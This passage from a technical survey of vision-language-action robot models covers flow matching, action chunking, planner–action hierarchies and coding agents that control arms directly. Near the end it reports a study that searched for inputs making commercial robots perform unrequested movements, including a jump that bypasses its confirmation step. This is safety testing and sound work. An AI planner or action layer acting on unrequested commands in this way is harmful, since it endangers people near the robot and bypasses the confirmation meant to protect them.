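(Some papers print the target as $\epsilon - A$, which would need a minus sign in this second formula.)

Suppose the action is a single number, the hand's sideways movement in centimetres as it carries the mug past the tap. Half the demonstrations move it 2 cm to the left (+2) and half 2 cm to the right (−2). With noise from a standard bell curve, the ideal prediction for a current value $x$ is

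$$v = \frac{\hat A - x}{1-\tau}, \qquad \hat A = 2\tanh\!\left(\frac{2\tau x}{(1-\tau)^2}\right)$$

where $\hat A$ is the average of the two demonstrated actions, weighted by how likely each is to have led to $x$. Starting from a noise value of 0.60, four steps of 0.25 give:

| $\tau$ | Current value | Weighted average $\hat A$ | Direction $v$ | Next value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.00 | −0.60 | 0.45 |
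| 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.95 | 2.80 | 1.25 |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 2.00 | 2.99 | 2.00 |

The hand goes left. Starting from −0.60, the same calculation ends at −2 and the hand goes right. A single step of size 1 would give 0.60 − 0.60 = 0, the average of the two demonstrated movements, and the mug would hit the tap. The first step favours neither side, but each later step favours one side more strongly.

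### π0

*π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) attaches an action expert with 300 million parameters to PaliGemma, an open VLM with 3 billion. The expert uses flow matching to produce actions in chunks of 50. Each action has 18 numbers, enough for the largest robot in the data, so flow matching generates all 900 numbers in a chunk together.

The two parts form one transformer with two sets of weights. Images and words go through the VLM's weights, while the robot's joint state and the noisy actions go through the expert's. The parts interact only through attention, which combines information from different places in the transformer's input. The expert can use the VLM's features, but those features don't depend on the noisy actions, so the VLM runs only once per chunk. With three cameras and a consumer GPU, processing the observation takes 46 milliseconds, and the expert's ten flow-matching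 steps take 27 more.

On robots that run at 50 Hz, π0 computes a new chunk of 50 actions every half second, after the robot has carried out the first 25 actions of the previous chunk, and runs open loop in between. Black and colleagues tried averaging the predictions of overlapping chunks, but this made the policy worse.

The training data included public datasets and about 10,000 hours of the company's own recordings, which covered 68 tasks on seven robot set-ups. The researchers then fine-tuned the model for particular jobs, using about 5 hours of data for the simplest and 100 or more for the hardest. The initial training data is uneven in quality, but it includes mistakes and recoveries, so the model can learn to recover from errors, which it couldn't learn from clean demonstrations alone. The fine-tuning data contains consistent, fluent demonstrations of how to do each job well.

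The researchers compared π0 with OpenVLA by training both models on their full data mixture and testing them ten times on each of five tasks, such as folding a shirt and clearing a table. π0 did better on all five and was close to perfect at folding shirts and at the easier table-clearing task. It still outperformed OpenVLA when they cut its training to 160,000 steps to match OpenVLA's.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of flow matching, because OpenVLA also predicted one action at a time and wasn't designed for high control rates. A much smaller model with flow matching and action chunks, but no VLM pretraining, also beat OpenVLA. The later version of π0 that generated compressed FAST tokens instead of using flow matching matched the original, so chunking probably explains a good part of the gap.

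### How much the motion generator matters

A cleaner test starts from the same VLM each time and changes only the action module attached to it. *CogACT* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) did this with five modules and a VLM of about 7 billion parameters. Training adjusted the VLM along with each module. The table gives average success on simulated tasks for two robots.

| Action module | Parameters | Average success |
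|---|---|---|
| Plain network, 3 layers | 3 million | 50.6% |
| Plain network, 7 layers | 89 million | 52.5% |
| Small diffusion transformer | 13 million | 58.5% |
| Medium diffusion transformer | 89 million | 62.5% |
| Large diffusion transformer | 308 million | 64.8% |

At 89 million parameters, the transformer was ten points better than the plain network. Even the largest module was less than a twentieth of the VLM's size, so this improved the policy with little increase in total size.

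The length of the chunk mattered even more. The success rate was 42.8% when the medium module predicted only the current action, 55.5% when it also predicted 3 future actions, 62.5% with 15 and 51.2% with 31.

The way the robot used the predictions also affected the results. Executing the first two actions of each chunk gave 50.7%, and averaging each new prediction with older ones for the same moment gave 58.9%. The best method, at 62.5%, gave more weight to older predictions that resembled the newest one, which makes the robot less likely to average a path to the left of the tap with one to the right.

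CogACT's VLM started from OpenVLA's weights, which makes their comparison unusually direct. Li and colleagues fine-tuned both on the same 391 demonstrations and tested them on a real arm that picked up fruit and stacked cups, bowls and blocks. CogACT's success rate averaged 71.2%, while OpenVLA's averaged 12.1%. A successor, *CogACT2*, appeared in 2026.

### GR00T N1 and the shortage of humanoid data

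A humanoid with two hands is harder to steer than a single arm, so demonstrations take more work to collect. *GR00T N1* (2025) describes NVIDIA's open model for such robots. The model has 2.2 billion parameters, 1.34 billion of them in the VLM, and generates 16 actions in four flow-matching steps, which takes 64 milliseconds. Each type of robot has its own small networks to convert joint readings and actions to and from a shared format, so the same model can also control a single arm.

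NVIDIA supplemented 88 hours of its own humanoid recordings with public robot data and two kinds of synthetic data. In simulation, software cut a few dozen demonstrations into segments, adapted the segments to new object positions and kept the attempts that worked. This produced the equivalent of 6,500 hours of demonstrations in 11 hours. NVIDIA also fine-tuned video generators on the 88 hours of recordings and used them to produce 827 hours of video of the robot following new instructions. Generating the video took about 105,000 GPU-hours, while pretraining the policy took about 50,000 on a faster type of GPU.

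Generated videos, like videos of people, contain no motor commands. NVIDIA therefore trained a network to compare two frames and produce a code for the change between them, such as the right arm moving left. GR00T N1 learns to predict these codes as if they were the actions of another type of robot.

Before any task-specific fine-tuning, a real humanoid scored 11.5 out of 15 at passing an object from one hand to the other and placing it on a shelf, and 11 out of 15 at putting an unfamiliar object in an unfamiliar container. A correct grasp without a successful placement earned half a point, and 15 trials per task is a small sample.

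### Protecting what the VLM has learned

In π0, training passes gradients, the signals used to adjust a network's weights, from the untrained expert back into the VLM. The expert's errors therefore change the VLM too, which can damage the VLM's understanding of language. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues show π0 picking up a piece of rubbish after being told to put a spoon in the bin. A robot with this problem might recognise both the mug and the sponge but reach for whichever one its demonstrations usually began with.

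Their remedy, knowledge insulation, gives each part its own training signal. In simplified form, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_j \log p_\phi(z_j \mid o, z_{<j}) \;+\; \big\lVert v_\theta(A^\tau, \text{sg}[h_\phi], \tau) - (A-\epsilon)\big\rVert^2$$

The first term trains the VLM's weights $\phi$ to predict the actions as FAST tokens $z_j$. The second trains the expert's weights $\theta$ with flow matching. The expert receives the VLM's features $h_\phi$, but the stop-gradient operation $\text{sg}$ prevents the expert's errors from changing $\phi$. The VLM still learns features that are useful for movement, because it has to predict the same movement in token form. The expert can't use those tokens as input, because it could learn to copy the answer from them, and they won't be available when the robot runs.

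On table clearing, π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the model trained on both outputs to reach a similar level. A version that produced only tokens learned quickly but took twice as long to clear the table. Training on both outputs adds about 20% to the computation, but needing fewer steps saves more than that.

The model could also follow instructions well without gradient blocking when its training data included general images and text. This extra data was particularly important for handling unfamiliar objects. GR00T N1 instead protects the language part of its VLM by freezing it during fine-tuning, while the image encoder continues to learn.

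The gains were less clear on a set of real tabletop tasks, where the insulated model scored 0.55 ± 0.09 and π0 scored 0.49 ± 0.09. Driess and colleagues also report that their model still sometimes ignores instructions, probably because the demonstrations in a scene often show the same behaviour.

### Computing the next chunk while the arm moves

Even a fast action expert takes longer than the 20 milliseconds between commands at 50 Hz. The simplest solution is to pause after each chunk, but this slows the robot and produces stop-and-go movements absent from its training data. The robot could instead continue with the old chunk while the model computes a new one, but the old chunk might take the mug to the left of the tap and the new one to the right. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) points out that switching between two chunks can make the arm jerk even when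 both are valid.

Black, Galliker and Levine proposed real-time chunking in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025). If computing a chunk takes $\delta$ seconds and commands are $\Delta t$ seconds apart, the robot will execute about $d = \delta/\Delta t$ more actions from the old chunk before the new one is ready. The method keeps those actions fixed in the new chunk and has the model fill in the rest, much as image software fills in a missing part of a photograph.

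Suppose a chunk has 50 actions, the robot has carried out 25 of them, and the delay is 6 commands. The new chunk then has three parts:

| Actions in the new chunk | Influence of the old chunk |
|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | Full, because the robot will execute the old actions anyway |
| 7 to 25 | Gradually decreasing, so new images can change the plan |
| 26 to 50 | None, because the old chunk ends here |

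At each flow-matching step, the software estimates the finished chunk, compares it with what remains of the old one and adjusts the direction to reduce the difference. This requires no retraining, but it increases the model's computing time from 76 to 97 milliseconds.

Black and colleagues tested real-time chunking with π0.5 on six two-armed tasks, including moving four items from a counter into a sink. When they added 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay, real-time chunking worked as well as before, while the robot that paused between chunks became steadily slower. Averaging overlapping chunks shook the arms enough to trigger their safety stop. Even with the pauses subtracted, the robot finished tasks sooner with real-time chunking than with pausing, apparently because it made fewer mistakes. The benefit was especially large when the robot had to light a candle with a match, which it could try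 only once.

The method makes movement smoother but can't shorten the robot's reaction time. With an added 200 milliseconds, the delay lasts about 16 commands, or roughly a third of a second.

### π0.7: telling the model how to do the task

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the design to about 5 billion parameters, with 860 million in the action expert. The model uses knowledge insulation and learns real-time chunking during training, from simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds, so the method no longer adds computing time on the robot.

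The larger change is in the prompt. Earlier models in the series received a short description of the task. π0.7 can also receive the current subtask, a description of how well the attempt should go, and pictures of the intended result. For the mug, the text might read "Task: put the mug in the sink. Subtask: pick up the mug. Speed: 2000. Quality: 5. Mistake: false. Control mode: joint." Speed is the length of the attempt in time steps, and quality runs from 1 to 5.

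These labels are a more detailed version of the "Advantage: positive" label in $\pi^*_{0.6}$. When the model runs on the robot, the prompt always specifies top quality and no mistakes. To test the labels' effect, the researchers trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of their laundry data and on all of it. Performance kept improving as they added worse data with the labels, but without the labels, more data could make the model worse.

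The pictures, called subgoal images, show what each camera should see a few seconds later, such as the gripper closed around the mug's handle. A separate image generator with 14 billion parameters produces them from the current view and the subtask. This takes 1.25 seconds on four data-centre GPUs, and the robot keeps moving meanwhile. The images helped when an instruction went against a pattern in the training data. In that data, food went from the fridge to the microwave, and π0.7 needed subgoal images to move it back to the fridge.

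Without fine-tuning for each task, π0.7 roughly matched the specialised $\pi^*_{0.6}$ models at making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes. Part of that success comes from its training data, which included attempts by those specialised models.

#### A robot that had never folded laundry

With subgoal images, π0.7 folded shirts in 80% of trials on a pair of large industrial arms for which the company had no laundry data. The folding demonstrations came from smaller, lighter arms. The operators of those arms had tilted the gripper, but π0.7 gripped the cloth from straight above.

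Ten experienced operators, who had also never folded a shirt with the large arms and had no practice beforehand, succeeded in 80.6% of their 30 trials. π0.7 therefore matched a skilled person's first attempts by remote control. That is a much lower standard than folding by hand, or than what the same operators might manage after a day with the new arms.

#### Coaching a new task in words

π0.7 could do some short tasks for which nobody had deliberately collected robot data, such as pressing the plunger of a French press. Longer ones were too much for a single instruction. Asking it to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer would not work, according to Ai and colleagues, but a person could coach it through loading the air fryer with instructions like "open the air fryer". Earlier models mostly failed even with coaching because they didn't follow the instructions well enough.

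The researchers then used the coaching sessions to train a separate high-level model to give the instructions. On five tasks, the robot did about as well with this model as with a live coach. Teaching the task had required a coach's sentences but no new recordings of someone steering the arms.

Success rates are often above 90% on familiar tasks but between 60% and 80% on unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar combinations of task and robot. It is also hard to establish that a task is unfamiliar, because similar appliances appeared in videos of people and in outside datasets, and the company's own data is so large that it may include related skills under other names. Ai and colleagues suggest that the model may mostly be recombining what it has seen, which would still be useful to someone who wants a new task done. Removing the most varied fifth of the data hurt performance on new tasks far more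 than removing a random fifth, which supports this account.

### What builders gained and gave up

Developers adopted action experts mainly for speed. Running the VLM only once per chunk of actions made large pretrained models practical for controlling two-armed robots at 50 Hz.

The expert, however, has to learn movement from a lot of robot data. π0 used about 10,000 hours for general training, then more for each difficult task. Synthetic data, labels for poor attempts and coaching all extend this data, but each still starts with robots that people steered.

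The connection between the language model and the motion generator is also no easier to read than a string of action tokens. In CogACT it is a single vector of numbers, and in π0 it is spread across the layers of the transformer. π0.7's subtasks and subgoal images are easier to inspect, but they show only what the motion generator is supposed to do, and its output may differ. Because the generator starts from random noise, the same images and instruction can send the mug left of the tap on one run and right on the next. An engineer who wants to reproduce a collision exactly therefore needs a record of the noise as well.

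## Pairing a slow reasoning model with a fast action model

When a person coached π0.7 through an unfamiliar task, the person chose each step and the robot's model carried it out. In many systems, a second model, usually a VLM, replaces the person as the planner. It periodically assesses the scene and chooses the next step, while a VLA or a smaller policy continuously controls the robot. The planner may send its instructions as a sentence, a phrase describing a movement, a path drawn on the camera image, or a vector of numbers, and the format limits what it can specify.

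### Sentences and motion phrases

*Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) pairs π0 with a planner built on the same 3-billion-parameter VLM. The planner receives the camera images and the person's request, and writes a short instruction for π0 to carry out, such as "pick up the cup". It runs again after one second, or immediately if the person speaks. On a 50 Hz robot, π0 therefore produces about 50 movement commands for each instruction.

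To train the planner, the researchers cut demonstrations into skills lasting one to three seconds and had another VLM invent a request that could have led to each skill. For picking up lettuce, the request might be "Can you add some lettuce for me?"

In tests on clearing tables, making sandwiches and collecting groceries, the planner's instruction accuracy was over 40% higher than GPT-4o's. GPT-4o, which had a list of π0's most common skills but no training on robot data, sometimes told the robot to pick up a new object while the gripper was full, and once told it to "pick up bermuda triangle". π0 also did worse without a planner. Even after training on the same invented requests, it often cleared the whole table when told to take only the yellowish things. When an expert typed the commands, π0 made almost no mistakes, so most failures on these tasks came from choosing the wrong command.

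*RT-H* (Belkhale, Ding and colleagues, 2024) moved the hand-over from reasoning to action down to the level of individual arm movements. Its model, which has the same 55-billion-parameter design as the largest RT-2, first writes a phrase such as "move arm forward" and then generates action tokens based on that phrase. The phrases help the model apply what it learns from one task to another, because tasks with different instructions can share movements. Picking up a can and pouring from a cup, for example, both start with the same reaching movements. Software derived more than 2,500 training phrases from the recorded arm movements, without human labelling.

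The phrase and the action both change at every step, and generating them one after the other would double the delay. RT-H therefore predicts the next step's phrase at the same time as the current action. This makes it nearly as fast as RT-2, whose largest version ran at 1 to 3 Hz.

On eight difficult tasks, such as opening a jar of pistachios, RT-H succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 25% for RT-2. RT-H did much worse when the researchers replaced each phrase with an arbitrary class number, so the words themselves helped. People could also correct the robot by typing a different phrase. After training on 30 corrected episodes per task, RT-H's success rate rose to 63%. RT-2's fell to 13% after it learned from people steering the arm.

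### A path drawn on the image

Instructions in words, even "move arm left", don't specify exactly where the hand should go. In *HAMSTER* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a 13-billion-parameter VLM draws the gripper's route on the camera image and marks where the gripper should close and open. A smaller policy, which also receives 3D measurements, follows the route. The VLM usually runs only once or a few times per task.

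Paths are easier to obtain than motor commands because software can extract them from simulations or from video of a different robot. The VLM learned from 320,000 simulated examples, 110,000 examples from existing robot recordings, and RoboPoint's pointing data. None of this data came from the robot or room used in the tests. The smaller policy needed 320 demonstrations on the test robot.

Across 74 real tasks, HAMSTER's average success rate was 20 percentage points higher than OpenVLA's, a relative gain of 50%. To check whether the simulated data alone explained the gain, Li and colleagues also trained OpenVLA on that data. On six basic tasks, OpenVLA scored 0.54 with the data and 0.58 without it. The test was small, but it supports the idea that data from other sources transfers better when a model learns paths from it than when it learns actions.

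A path can't specify force or rotation, so the policy can't learn from it to grip a thin glass gently or keep a full mug upright. A flat path also lacks depth. *3D HAMSTER* (2026) points out that a policy working in 3D has to give each point on such a path the depth of whatever surface lies beneath it. If the path is meant to carry a mug through the air above a countertop, its points end up on the countertop. The planner in *3D HAMSTER* therefore outputs a 3D path.

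### A hidden vector

The humanoid-robot maker Figure dropped the readable message in February 2025. Figure's *Helix* describes a 7-billion-parameter VLM that runs 7 to 9 times a second and condenses the scene and instruction into a single vector. An 80-million-parameter network combines the latest vector with new camera images and outputs movement targets at 200 Hz, or 22 to 29 times per vector.

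The two networks train together, and errors in the movement adjust the VLM through the vector. Knowledge insulation, by contrast, blocks such signals to protect the VLM. Training also gives the fast network slightly outdated vectors, to match what it will receive on the robot. Figure reports that its robots picked up thousands of unfamiliar objects, but gives no success rate.

Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* adds a third network, which runs at 1,000 Hz and handles balance and contact. In the company's main demonstration, a humanoid unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, performing 61 actions in order without help. The result is impressive, but a single run doesn't show how often the robot would succeed.

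| Hand-over | What the planner might pass on for the mug | Planner runs | Action model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence (Hi Robot) | "Pick up the mug" | Every second, or when someone speaks | Up to 50 commands a second, in chunks |
| Motion phrase (RT-H) | "Move arm forward" | Every step | Every step, nearly as fast as RT-2 |
| Path (HAMSTER) | A line to the handle and on to the sink, with a grasp and a release marked | Once or a few times per task | Every step |
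| Hidden vector (Helix) | Numbers with no readable meaning | 7 to 9 Hz | 200 Hz |

### When the mug slips

Suppose a robot with Hi Robot's arrangement has to put a mug in the sink. The timings are invented. At the start, the planner writes "pick up the mug" and π0 begins to reach. After 2.6 seconds the gripper closes on the handle, but the mug slips out. The planner runs again at 3 seconds, and the images show the mug still on the counter, so it repeats "pick up the mug". π0 opens the gripper and tries again. By 6 seconds the mug is in the gripper, and the planner changes the command to "put the mug in the sink".

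π0 might start the retry before the planner replies, because its own cameras show the mug and its training data includes recoveries. But if the planner misread the image at 3 seconds, it would send the arm to the sink with an empty gripper.

The other designs recover from the slip differently. If the slip knocked the mug aside, HAMSTER's planner has to draw a new path, because the old one still leads to where the handle was. With RT-H, someone watching could correct the robot by typing "move arm left". Helix would produce a new vector in about an eighth of a second, but an engineer couldn't tell from the vector whether it reflected the slip.

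### One network that writes the step and then acts

Hi Robot's two models were almost identical, and Shi and colleagues suggested merging them. *π0.5* (2025) describes a model that does both jobs. Given an instruction $\ell$ and an observation $o$, it first writes a subtask $\hat\ell$ and then generates an action chunk $A$:

$$\pi(A, \hat\ell \mid o, \ell) = \pi(A \mid o, \hat\ell)\;\pi(\hat\ell \mid o, \ell)$$

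The movement depends on the original instruction only through the subtask. If someone asks for the mug to be put in the sink upside down and the model writes only "put the mug in the sink", the instruction to turn it over is lost.

π0.5 sends targets to the arms and wheels at 50 Hz. The researchers tested it in three homes that were not in its training data, on tasks that included putting dishes in the sink. Many of the tasks took two to five minutes, and the model worked out steps such as "pick up the cup" from a general instruction.

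They also compared different sources of subtasks while generating movement the same way. The model did best when it wrote its own subtasks, outperforming even a version in which a human expert chose them. The second-best model wrote no subtasks while running but had learned to predict them in training. A model trained without subtasks did significantly worse. Much of the benefit therefore came from learning to predict subtasks during training, and writing them at run time added a smaller gain. GPT-4, which chose subtasks without any robot training, did worst.

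Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had OpenVLA write much more before each action. Their method, ECoT, produces a plan, the current subtask, a movement such as "move left", the gripper's position in the image and a box around each object. Other models took seven days to generate the training text for more than 2.5 million recorded steps.

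ECoT raised OpenVLA's success rate by 28 percentage points on tasks with new objects, scenes and instructions. This figure combines the effects of learning from the extra text and generating it at run time, which the π0.5 comparison separated.

Generating the text also slows the policy, because each step takes 350 tokens instead of 7. If the delay grew in proportion, a policy that normally produced six actions a second would take about eight seconds per action. To reduce the delay, Zawalski and colleagues tried keeping the plan fixed for several steps. They also tried running two copies of the model, one updating the plan while the other acted on the latest version, which again pairs slow reasoning with fast action.

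### Gemini Robotics: the action model as a tool

Google DeepMind has kept the planner and the action model separate. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) pairs an embodied reasoning model, ER 1.5, with a VLA to form the core of a robot agent. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes the versions released in July 2026. The new VLA can control a humanoid's whole body, including walking and individual finger movements, while ER 2 plans, talks to people and tracks progress.

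ER 2 uses the VLA as a tool, a function it can call by name. A developer can also give it tools for navigation or web search. For the mug, ER 2 could call the VLA with "pick up the mug", follow the video as the arm moves, and call it again with "put the mug in the sink" once the grasp succeeds. Hansen and Xu explain that ER 2 can plan the next step during the current movement, which avoids a pause between the two. According to Parada, the pair can handle tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions.

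Google DeepMind tested this orchestration in three ways: with a VLA on a real robot, with a VLA in simulation, and with a person steering the robot in response to the model's calls. ER 2 outperformed ER 1.6 in all three. Because a person can carry out almost any sensible command, failures in the third test mostly point to the planner. All three tests compare ER 2 with its predecessor, so they don't show how much a planner adds to the VLA alone.

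The release also introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a safety benchmark for models that direct a VLA. It tests whether the model refuses unsafe tool calls, recognises when a task is impossible and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. In the kitchen, the model might have to refuse to move a mug of boiling water past someone's face, or report that the mug is on a shelf the robot can't reach. In a separate demonstration, ER 2 stopped a humanoid when a person came near and had it resume work once the area was clear.

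### Adding a planner to a finished action model

*Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (Galanti, Shah and Dao, 2026) tests how much a planner can add without retraining the action model. In its system, Pigey, a general-purpose VLM (Claude Opus 4.7 in the real-robot tests) directs two existing components: π0.5, with its weights frozen, and TiPToP, a conventional grasp planner that uses a VLM to find objects.

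Pigey uses the grasp planner for rigid objects and π0.5 for cloth, cables and objects inside containers. After a grasp, a sensor measures how far the gripper has closed. If the gripper is empty, Pigey looks again and retries once, using the object's current position. If that fails too, it switches to π0.5, and if π0.5 makes no progress, Pigey can switch back to the grasp planner. It can't place an object until it has confirmed the grasp.

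The researchers ran 30 tabletop tasks five times each:

| Type of task | π0.5 alone | TiPToP alone | Pigey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pick and place | 95% | 80% | 100% |
| World knowledge | 0% | 90% | 100% |
| Conditional logic | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| Spatial reasoning | 20% | 75% | 100% |
| Several steps | 0% | 25% | 100% |
| Obstacles and safety | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Recovery from disturbances | 10% | 0% | 90% |
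| Memory | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| All tasks | 16.7% | 48.7% | 97.3% |

"Orchestration gap" is Galanti and colleagues' term for the difference between what frozen skills achieve alone and what they achieve under an agent's direction. The rise from 16.7% to 97.3% overstates that gap for π0.5, because Pigey could also use the grasp planner. On tasks that needed world knowledge, such as picking out an ingredient for ratatouille, TiPToP alone did almost as well as Pigey. The evidence for orchestration is stronger in the last four categories, where both components mostly failed by themselves. In one of these tasks, Pigey had to lift a container before it could pick up the doll hidden underneath.

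π0.5's errors also suggest that movement was rarely the problem. Of its 125 failures, 86 began with the wrong object and only one with a bad grasp. But the researchers had designed most of the tasks to test reasoning, so the results say little about tasks where the movement itself is difficult. Pigey failed four times, twice because of a grasp and twice because it wrongly concluded that it had succeeded.

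On LIBERO-PRO, Pigey raised average success from π0.5's 12.8% to 53.3%, again with extra tools for grasping and placing. Having a planner mattered more than which model was used, since average success ranged from 44.3% to 53.3% across seven models, one of which was tested at three effort levels. ASPIRE's programs have scored much higher on this benchmark, but its agents debugged them on each task beforehand, while Pigey had no practice on the tasks.

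These planners had no robot-specific training, apart from one Gemini Robotics ER model. Their results contrast with the poor results of GPT-4 and GPT-4o in the earlier studies. The models are newer, but Pigey also gives them more help. It limits their choices to object names that a detector has just returned, and it gives them a reason when a movement fails, such as an unreachable target. The experiments don't show how much each of these changes contributed.

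### When the two models disagree

When the work is split, the planner can give a sensible instruction that the action model can't carry out or interprets differently, a failure that neither model has alone. For example, the planner may write "rinse the mug" when the action model has only learned to put mugs down in sinks. The action model may put the mug in the sink instead, since a VLA always produces some movement and usually has no way to signal that it can't follow an instruction. Given an image of the mug under the tap, the planner may then conclude that the rinsing is under way.

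Hi Robot identifies one cause, which is that the planner and action model are trained separately and the planner learns what π0 can do only from the training examples. Even a correct command can fail because of its wording. Pigey prompts the planner to use short, concrete commands like those in π0.5's training data, because extra description makes π0.5 perform worse.

In *Lost Between Mind, Model Collaboration, and Motion*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for such mismatches in four commercial robots, three humanoid and one four-legged. In each, a large language model interprets speech or text, and a separate action layer converts its output into predefined movements. Over 133,400 runs, the researchers found many cases in which a robot moved without being asked to.

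Some of these errors began in the language model, which interpreted an ordinary remark as a request. In others, the language model interpreted the person correctly, but the action layer treated ordinary text in the model's reply as a command. One robot normally asks for confirmation before a risky jump, but such a mismatch could make it jump without asking, because the language model hadn't detected a request to jump.

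On one robot, the researchers triggered 94% of the available actions without an explicit command, counting an action if the same input triggered it again in at least one of six repeats. They were searching for inputs that would cause errors, so this figure doesn't measure how often errors happen in normal use. These robots' action layers also use fixed lists of movements, and some rely on simple text matching, so a learned VLA may fail differently. But the safety problem is similar, because a planner could pass ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether its decisions are safe, even if the action layer then did something else.

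Researchers have started to work on the connection between the two models. *ProGAL-VLA* (Darabi and Trivedi, 2026) matches each of the planner's subgoals to an object in a 3D map of the scene before the robot acts. On LIBERO-Plus, this raised robustness to changes in the robot from 30.3% to 71.5%, and it made the policy three to four times less likely to ignore the instruction. The system can also detect ambiguity, such as when "the mug" could refer to two objects.

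*Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) leaves the action model unchanged and adapts the commands. The method searches for wordings that make the VLA do what the person wants, then trains a language model to produce them as the task unfolds. The language model can also withhold a command. Like KnowNo, the method uses conformal prediction, here to limit how often a rewording makes the robot's behaviour worse. This limit depends on the same assumption about new situations as KnowNo's.

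## Letting a general-purpose model run the robot step by step

Pigey still relied on a trained policy or a grasp planner to produce each movement. In 2026, general-purpose models became good enough at reading images and writing code to work without either. A model with no robot training reads the camera images, calculates a target for the gripper, sends it to the robot, checks the result and chooses the next step. PIVOT tried something similar in 2024, but GPT-4V could only choose among arrows drawn on the image. Most of the evidence for the newer approach comes from September and October 2026 and concerns GPT-6 Astra.

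To put the mug in the sink, the model might request an overhead image and a close-up, choose a pixel on the handle, and write a few lines of Python to convert that pixel into a position. It moves the gripper to a point 10 cm above the handle and takes another close-up. If the handle is 6 mm to the left of the estimate, the model corrects the target before lowering the gripper. If the fingers close completely, they have missed the handle, so the model looks again and tries another angle. Nobody has to write a `pick` function or list in advance everything that could go wrong.

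### Agent as Policy

*Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* puts a coding agent in charge of a real arm, or of two arms for folding a towel. At step $k$ the agent chooses a tool call

$$u_k \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid g, I, H_k, W_k)$$

Here $g$ is the task, $I$ is the documentation of the robot's interface, $H_k$ is the record of the session so far, and $W_k$ is the agent's folder of programs, notes and images. The weights $\theta$ stay fixed. This is a policy in the same sense as π0, but its output can be a single command or a program that sends many.

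The interface has seven commands. `frames` takes pictures, `state` reports the joint angles and the gripper's pose, `move_ee` and `move_joints` move the arm, `gripper` opens and closes the fingers, and `status` and `help` describe the interface itself. One camera points down at the table, and another, on the wrist, also measures depth. After each movement, the agent learns how far the arm ended up from its target.

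The researchers tested GPT-6 Astra on eight task configurations, giving the instructions as a video, a picture or a sentence. A person judged every result. The times and costs below are averages over successful trials, and the costs are for the model only.

| Task | Successes | Time | Cost | Faster variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assemble eight parts into four pairs | 8 of 10 | 37.2 min | $16.62 | 5 of 5, 7.6 min, $3.82 |
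| Build a pyramid from six blocks | 10 of 10 | 21.6 min | $11.69 | 5 of 5, 10.0 min, $4.19 |
| Build two towers | 10 of 10 | 20.6 min | $9.92 | 5 of 5, 6.6 min, $2.82 |
| Build one six-block tower | 9 of 10 | 28.2 min | $14.93 | not tested |
| Turn six dice to a given number | 10 of 10 | 37.9 min | $21.07 | 5 of 5, 17.1 min, $7.52 |
| Throw an object at a target | 9 of 10 | 11.1 min | $8.24 | 4 of 5, 3.6 min, $1.69 |
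| Fold a towel, one end after the other | 5 of 5 | 50.8 min | $24.14 | not tested |
| Fold a towel, both ends together | 3 of 5 | 21.4 min | $7.46 | not tested |

Success was at least 80% in seven of the eight. The assembly task required some precision because the tightest pair of parts leaves a gap of only 0.73 mm all round.

The agent also writes its own perception code. The overhead camera doesn't measure depth, so in one assembly run, the agent wrote a program that located objects by combining the lines of sight from both cameras. If the cameras are at $t_1$ and $t_2$ and the lines point along $d_1$ and $d_2$, the program finds the distances $a$ and $b$ that minimise

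$$\lVert (t_1 + a\,d_1) - (t_2 + b\,d_2) \rVert$$

and takes the midpoint between the two closest points as the object's position. The remaining gap between the lines is a useful check. For the mug, a gap of 2 mm would be reassuring, but a gap of 4 cm would suggest that the agent had picked the handle in one image and the rim in the other.

In another assembly run, a tube fell over when the gripper released it. The agent picked it up again at a 15° tilt, set it down upright and backed the gripper away to check that the tube stayed standing. The run took 48.6 minutes, of which planning and reasoning took about 33 (68.2%) and robot movement about 11 (23.5%). Even if the arm had moved instantly, the run would have taken about 37 minutes.

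The faster variant in the table makes the robot wait for the model less often. The agent submits a short sequence of measurements and movements, and the software stops the sequence if a measurement fails or the arm ends up somewhere unexpected. The software also handles routine geometry, so the agent doesn't have to rewrite that code. Average time fell by more than half on all five configurations the researchers tested.

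They also tested whether making decisions during the task was worth the extra time. For three assembly and building tasks, they used Graph-as-Policy and ASPIRE to prepare programs with the same model and robot functions, then froze the programs before the scored trials. ASPIRE's programs succeeded in 70 of 75 simulated trials but only 3 of 25 real ones, even though ASPIRE had also revised them on the real robot. Graph-as-Policy's programs failed all 25 real trials, while Agent as Policy succeeded in 23 of 25. The researchers adapted both of the other methods to their robot themselves, so specialists in those methods might have done better. But the frozen programs may have failed because they couldn't adapt to object positions that changed from trial to trial.

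ASPIRE's programs were still cheaper to repeat. Preparation for assembling two pairs of parts cost $18.90. A successful run then took 2.9 minutes and needed no coding model, while Agent as Policy took 9.2 minutes and cost $4.47 each time. ASPIRE's cost per success would fall below $4.47 with its fifth success, which would take about a dozen attempts at its measured success rate of two in five.

Some models do this job much better than others. On the same two-pair assembly, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 succeeded in all five trials, Claude Fable 5.1 in three, GPT-5.6 Terra in one and GPT-5.6 Luna in none. Average times for successful runs ranged from 9 minutes for Astra to 28 for Fable. Raising Astra's reasoning effort made little difference. It succeeded in all 15 trials across three settings, averaging 9 to 10 minutes at each. Terra succeeded more often when it could read notes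 that Astra had saved from its own runs.

### How much motion one decision covers

Suppose a task needs $M$ seconds of movement and $n$ decisions that take $d$ seconds each. If the robot waits for every decision, the total time is

$$T = M + n\,d$$

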